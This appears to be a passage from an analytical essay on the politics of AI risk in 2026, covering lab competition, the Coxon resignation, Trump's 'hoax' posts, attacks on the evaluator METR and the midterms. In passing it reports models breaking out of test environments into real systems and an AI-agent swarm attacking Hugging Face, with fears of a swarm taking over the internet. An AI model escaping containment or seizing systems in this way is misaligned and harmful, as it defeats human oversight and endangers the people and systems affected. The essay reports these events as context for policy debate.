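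Many employees at the leading AI companies blame competition for making it hard to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, they wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. The statement had 1,171 signatures when the organisers counted them, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The total had passed 1,200 by the following day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,300 by September (Fortune, 2026).

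Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses customers while its rivals carry on, but none falls behind if they all slow down together.

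Competition is not a complete explanation either. If slowing down alone would cost a company $50 billion, and the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion at Jones's $10 million per life, then slowing down would be worth the cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.0015 percentage points. Leaders who accept that valuation and still race must either think that slowing down alone would barely reduce the risk, or give their company's interests more weight than everyone else's lives. The first view is reasonable if they expect a less careful rival to take the lead. It is also a belief about AI risk, though even very worried people can hold it.

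Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

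The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and doesn't account for how much safer the extra work might make Anthropic's systems. But it supports the signatories' view that one company can do little to slow the field. It also suggests that the delay was a fairly modest sacrifice for a company whose leaders consider the danger severe.

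OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" over their handling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say that OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

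Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers claim that it fired them because its managers doubted AI risk. The researchers warned in a letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, safety staff at a company can do less than their number suggests, and outside evaluators may learn less from them. Nobody outside the company has enough evidence to settle the dispute.

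### Data that could separate belief from other causes

Safety budgets rose after ChatGPT's release, but so did donors' wealth, the number of trained researchers and the abilities of the models they could study. Comparing budgets before and after 2022 therefore can't show how much of the rise came from changes in belief.

Grant reviews offer a better test. A funder could ask reviewers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is before they see any proposals, then assign each proposal to several reviewers at random. For each review, it could estimate

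score = quality of the proposal + *b* × reviewer's estimate of the risk + everything else

If *b* is positive, worried reviewers score the same proposals higher than doubtful reviewers do. Random assignment prevents the worried reviewers from choosing the best proposals. But they may still differ from doubtful reviewers in other ways, such as knowing more about safety, so the funder would also need to record reviewers' expertise. A stronger version would give half of the reviewers a summary of new evidence about AI risk and see whether their scores changed. It would need far more participants than Field's experiment had.

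A similar record for jobs would help explain the shortage of staff. Universities and companies could ask people who turned down safety positions whether they doubted the danger, wanted a higher salary or could not find a supervisor. The answers would be more useful if researchers also followed those who accepted, since people don't always know or admit their reasons.

For the companies, the most informative data would be how much computing power each safety team requested every quarter, how much it received and why managers refused the rest. The reasons would distinguish managers who reject a project because they think the danger is imaginary from those who agree that it matters but give the processors to a product launch because of competition.

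## How politicians and industry groups have used doubt

People who want to avoid rules on AI can use doubt about its dangers, whether or not they share that doubt. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018), who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether companies might one day treat warnings about superintelligence as cigarette makers had treated warnings about cancer. He found only hints of this at the time. Eight years later, the US president called the danger a hoax and both sides of the argument spent heavily on the midterm elections, so there is now much more evidence for testing Baum's idea.

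### The tobacco precedent

Politicized skepticism is doubt that people promote for political or commercial ends, whatever the evidence. The classic case began in December 1953, when the heads of several US cigarette companies met because scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly. The request sounded responsible, and the companies could repeat it indefinitely because science always leaves some questions open.

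Baum traces the same method through later disputes over acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. Companies with profits at stake usually worked alongside people who opposed regulation on principle. Both groups were trying to persuade officials and voters rather than scientists.

In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum expected AI companies to acquire the same motive to spread doubt as fossil fuel companies if superintelligence began to look profitable and governments threatened to restrict it. A survey of 45 projects to build AGI had found only two that dismissed the risks, but he didn't find this very reassuring, because ExxonMobil's own scientists had confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

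Baum also thought the method could work better for AI than it had for tobacco. The people who know most about AI build it, whereas the agronomists who grew tobacco were not the leading experts on lung cancer. Many AI researchers already doubted the danger for their own reasons, so a company could quote honest skeptics without paying anyone. Nobody can decisively test a machine that doesn't exist yet. Some of the companies, such as Google and Facebook, also control much of what people read.

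### Where the comparison fails

The tobacco comparison has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's comparison with climate change denial. Cigarette companies that denied the link with cancer were contradicting studies of people who had already died, while skeptics about AI risk contradict only forecasts and theoretical arguments. A call for more research means something different in the AI debate, since most AI researchers who worry about the danger also ask for it.

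Baum accepts that the skeptics may be right. He adds that politicized skepticism could do good if it prevented rules that would have made matters worse.

AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies, in that the heads of several have warned that their own products might kill everyone, or something close to it. AlgorithmWatch sees these warnings as a new strategy with the same aim of avoiding regulation. Baum raised this possibility in 2018 and compared it to polluters advertising their concern for the environment. But if the profit motive can lead companies either to deny risks or to warn of them, their public statements don't help show whether profit is the motive.

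Reassurance is worth little if the speaker would have given it regardless of the evidence. Outsiders can seldom tell when that is so, which makes most of the cases below harder to classify than Baum's definition suggests.

### New names for old institutes

US Vice President JD Vance gave a clear early sign of a change in official attitudes at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill a new industry, and advised suspicion when a large company asks for safety rules, because they might mainly benefit that company.

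Vance's argument was about priorities and who gains from regulation. He didn't claim that AI was harmless, and he said that safety concerns would not disappear altogether. The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the summit's declaration, but the British government objected partly because the text did too little on national security. Since the two governments had nearly opposite reasons, a refusal to sign is poor evidence that a government doubts the risks of AI.

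In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on studying how people might lose control of AI, and that July it launched the Alignment Project, although many people had taken the new name to mean that the government was less worried about catastrophe. The change reduced the institute's attention to present harms more than its attention to extreme risks.

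The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre kept its agreements with companies to test their models. Lutnick's department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as models helping people hack or make biological weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign rules on American technology. The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the new name, because officials can't demonstrate a loss of control over superintelligence before it happens, as they can with a model that writes working malware.

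### The industry's super PAC

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main donors. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million. The network has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

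The network's backers argue that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects large companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. A person could believe all of this and still think AI quite likely to cause a catastrophe. Andreessen rejects the existential-risk argument, but Brockman works for a company whose chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They can fund the same network without agreeing about the danger because they only need to agree about regulation.

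In October 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI chief strategy officer Jason Kwon separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

### Coxon's resignation

By the summer of 2026 the danger was less hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X.

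Newspapers mostly quoted Coxon's phrase about "gambling with our lives", but his argument was narrower. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the AI companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making these decisions alone.

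The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September they had 169 million views, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Coxon left two months before his stock options were due to vest, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

His former colleagues did not contradict him. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to ...". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob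 much more than I disagree with him."

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that asked for slower AI development. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He also wanted the leading companies to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, almost the same access as employees. Altman agreed about slowing down and asked the government to help with international coordination.

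Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research released videos in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their fears were sincere and not marketing. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Another participant, Geoffrey Irving, also criticised the company leaders, complaining that their version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post).

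After Coxon resigned, the people he was accusing agreed with him to an unusual extent. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because most of those who spoke up were safety specialists or had worried for years, and researchers who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to record a video about it.

### "The Hoax Buster"

Some of President Trump's allies offered an explanation for the alarm about AI before he commented on it. Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week after Coxon resigned, he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming election and with competition from open-source AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump combined this story with his own grievances.

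On 14 September, Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and that the one guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change. The same day he called Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over". A week later he was still mocking predictions of doom, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

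Trump gave almost no reasons to think that AI is safe. His posts were about China, his opponents and his own abilities, so they were dismissal rather than reasoned skepticism. They also served a political aim, since he had opposed AI regulation long before Coxon resigned. That isn't enough to show that he was insincere, because a politician can believe a convenient claim. Baum's definition depends on motive, which nobody outside the White House can observe.

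Trump's one real argument was about incentives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but Alexander uses nearly the same fact as evidence that the leaders are sincere.

Trump also did not dismiss AI risks consistently. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he credited his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The ban suggests that officials thought AI could cause serious harm, though the reason may instead have been the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

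### Attacks on safety groups

After Trump's posts, the criticism focused on METR, which Amodei had named as a suitable watchdog. On 15 September, the *New York Post* article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) described METR's staff as "woke elitists" and traced the group's origins to effective altruism. It also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned cryptocurrency executive who had invested in Anthropic. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported in the *Washington Examiner* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI.

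In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it regards as censorship, likens safety evaluators to the researchers who once advised social media companies on disinformation. It objects that the evaluator METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half of its money from the federal government.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, says in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was worried about AGI before either company hired him, and that an organised network helped him publicise his exit. If so, the press was wrong to present him as a programmer who was frightened by his own work. But Coxon's fear could still be justified, and Goertzel accepts that it "seems heartfelt".

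It is fair to question METR's independence, and the best case against it came from someone who wants stricter oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an auditor with such connections would have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. The *New York Post* also attacks METR, but only Gyges explains what a better watchdog would need.

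Not all opponents of the safety movement rely on accusations about people. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. This claim is about policy, so readers can judge it without knowing anyone's motives. It is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licensing.

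In 2018 Baum found that skeptics mostly did not attack scholars who worried about AI risk. The exception he gave was Oren Etzioni, who published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump and then apologised for it. The personal attacks of September 2026 resemble the climate dispute much more than anything Baum found.

### Johnston's 10,000 posts

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston tried to find out whether an organised campaign was behind the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time,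 and each became much more common straight after Coxon's resignation.

Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. He names three advocacy groups (Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future), Andreessen's venture capital firm and the *All-In* podcast. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

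He also found busy critics with no known connection to the industry, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about safety as industry hype. The left-leaning site Talking Points Memo asked a similar question in October, in an article headlined *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

Johnston is a participant in this dispute as the founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed him and the group in 2025 during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. His involvement is a reason to check his method. Its serious limit is that he chose the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his sample can't show what share of all critics have links to the industry.

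Accounts with industry links can write most of the posts criticising AI safety even when nearly all of the critics are independent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 critical accounts, 40 have industry links and post 100 times each, while the other 960 post three times each. The linked accounts make up only 4% of the critics but write 4,000 of the 6,880 posts, or 58%. A search for the busiest accounts would therefore find mostly accounts with industry links.

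The sudden increase in posts is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's posts had drawn more than 100 million views, and Amodei's essay had just proposed a large role for METR, so people who already disliked effective altruism had a new reason to say so on the same day. The accounts may also have copied arguments from each other's public posts. Stronger evidence would be payments, shared instructions, or the same unusual wording from people who claim not to know each other.

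*Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) describes an earlier, similar case. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers posted suspiciously similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Even in that case, Johnston wrote only that the similarities hinted at coordination. His evidence for September supports the more modest conclusion that groups with a financial or political interest greatly amplified opinions that many other people already held.

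The people issuing warnings were organised too. More than 1,000 AI company employees had signed a joint statement in July, and Palisade collected and released its videos as a project. Being organised does not show that either the signatories or the skeptics are insincere.

The safety side also has plenty of money, as Johnston acknowledges. By 6 November, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterms, according to figures Gage takes from the publication Transformer. Industry-allied groups spent $27.9 million, while groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry's power spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Philanthropic funders of AI safety expected to give far more than that in 2026, although most of it pays for research and training. Skeptics who complain about wealthy donors to AI safety are right that they exist. This differs considerably from tobacco, where the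 doctors who warned about smoking never had a larger campaign budget than the cigarette companies.

### From a hoax to an accord

Trump's disbelief did not stop his administration from acting on AI risk after 14 September. Fifteen days later, he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use it. The name therefore doesn't mean that the government had accepted warnings about superintelligence in the usual sense.

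On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government expects minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Several of these companies already have safety teams, so they may meet part of the commitment without changing anything. The auditors could make more difference if they are more independent than Gyges thinks METR is.

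The president had called the danger a hoax, but he may have had several reasons to ask for auditors. He may have objected to other people's rules. He had said that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, and an agreement that companies sign with him personally fits that idea. Public opinion may also have influenced him. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argued from the polls in mid-September that his position would hurt him (*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). The companies' leaders were also asking for government involvement, which made an agreement easy to reach.

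Trump's later remarks were mixed. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Doubt probably affected the form of the policy more than whether there was one. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's 2023 order, including its reporting requirements, and more than 16 months passed before he issued a fuller order. The 2026 accord relies on promises rather than law, but a government that took extinction seriously and feared falling behind China might have made the same choice, and competition with China is the reason Trump gives most often. Without records of how officials weighed doubt and competition,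 nobody can say how far doubt explains the reliance on promises.

There is even less evidence that the "hoax" posts reduced research. DARPA's AI Forge programme began under the same administration. The new safety teams and audits should increase demand for safety researchers, who are already scarce.

### What national security professionals think

The people who advise governments on security do not generally share Trump's view. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including retired generals, former under secretaries and people still serving in government. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) gives the main results.

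| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Hostile use of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons, is one of their top three concerns | 72% |
| The risk of an AI catastrophe is at or above the level they would accept in order to keep pursuing US leadership in AI | 61% |
| There is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more by 2050 | 40% |
| AI will operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within 10 years | 33% |

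The second and third rows show that only 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, yet 61% thought the risk had reached the limit of what they would accept. So at least a fifth must have thought the chance was below 5% but still uncomfortably high. Like some of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, they gave a low estimate but were still concerned.

The survey has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported it, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, so they can't represent all security officials. The organisers also overstated one result. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) says that respondents are "very confident" AI will escape human control within ten years, but only a third of them expected it. However,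 the survey closed just before the Hugging Face intrusion became known, and Mauro thinks that news would have affected the answers.

Some respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise, depend on "industry voices" and have no independent means of evaluating what companies tell them. An official in that position can't check Amodei's warning or Huang's reassurance, and may believe whichever one suits the administration. The institute also noticed that respondents strongly favoured mandatory regulation when answering anonymously, but that few security experts call for it in public. Trump's posts can't have caused that silence, because the survey ended two months before they appeared.

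### The midterm elections

The November 2026 elections changed who will decide these questions in Congress. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Two anti-industry groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Gage.

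These results are weak evidence that voters believe AI could cause human extinction, even though they look like a rejection of the industry. A group that picks vulnerable opponents in a year when their party is unpopular can win every race without changing any votes, and people have many reasons to oppose a data centre. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) nevertheless judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. The poll and this judgment are compatible, because voters who cared about AI may also have had other reasons to choose the same candidate.

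In Transformer's view, the result has made strong AI legislation much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need two thirds of the votes in each house, including some from Republicans, to override him.
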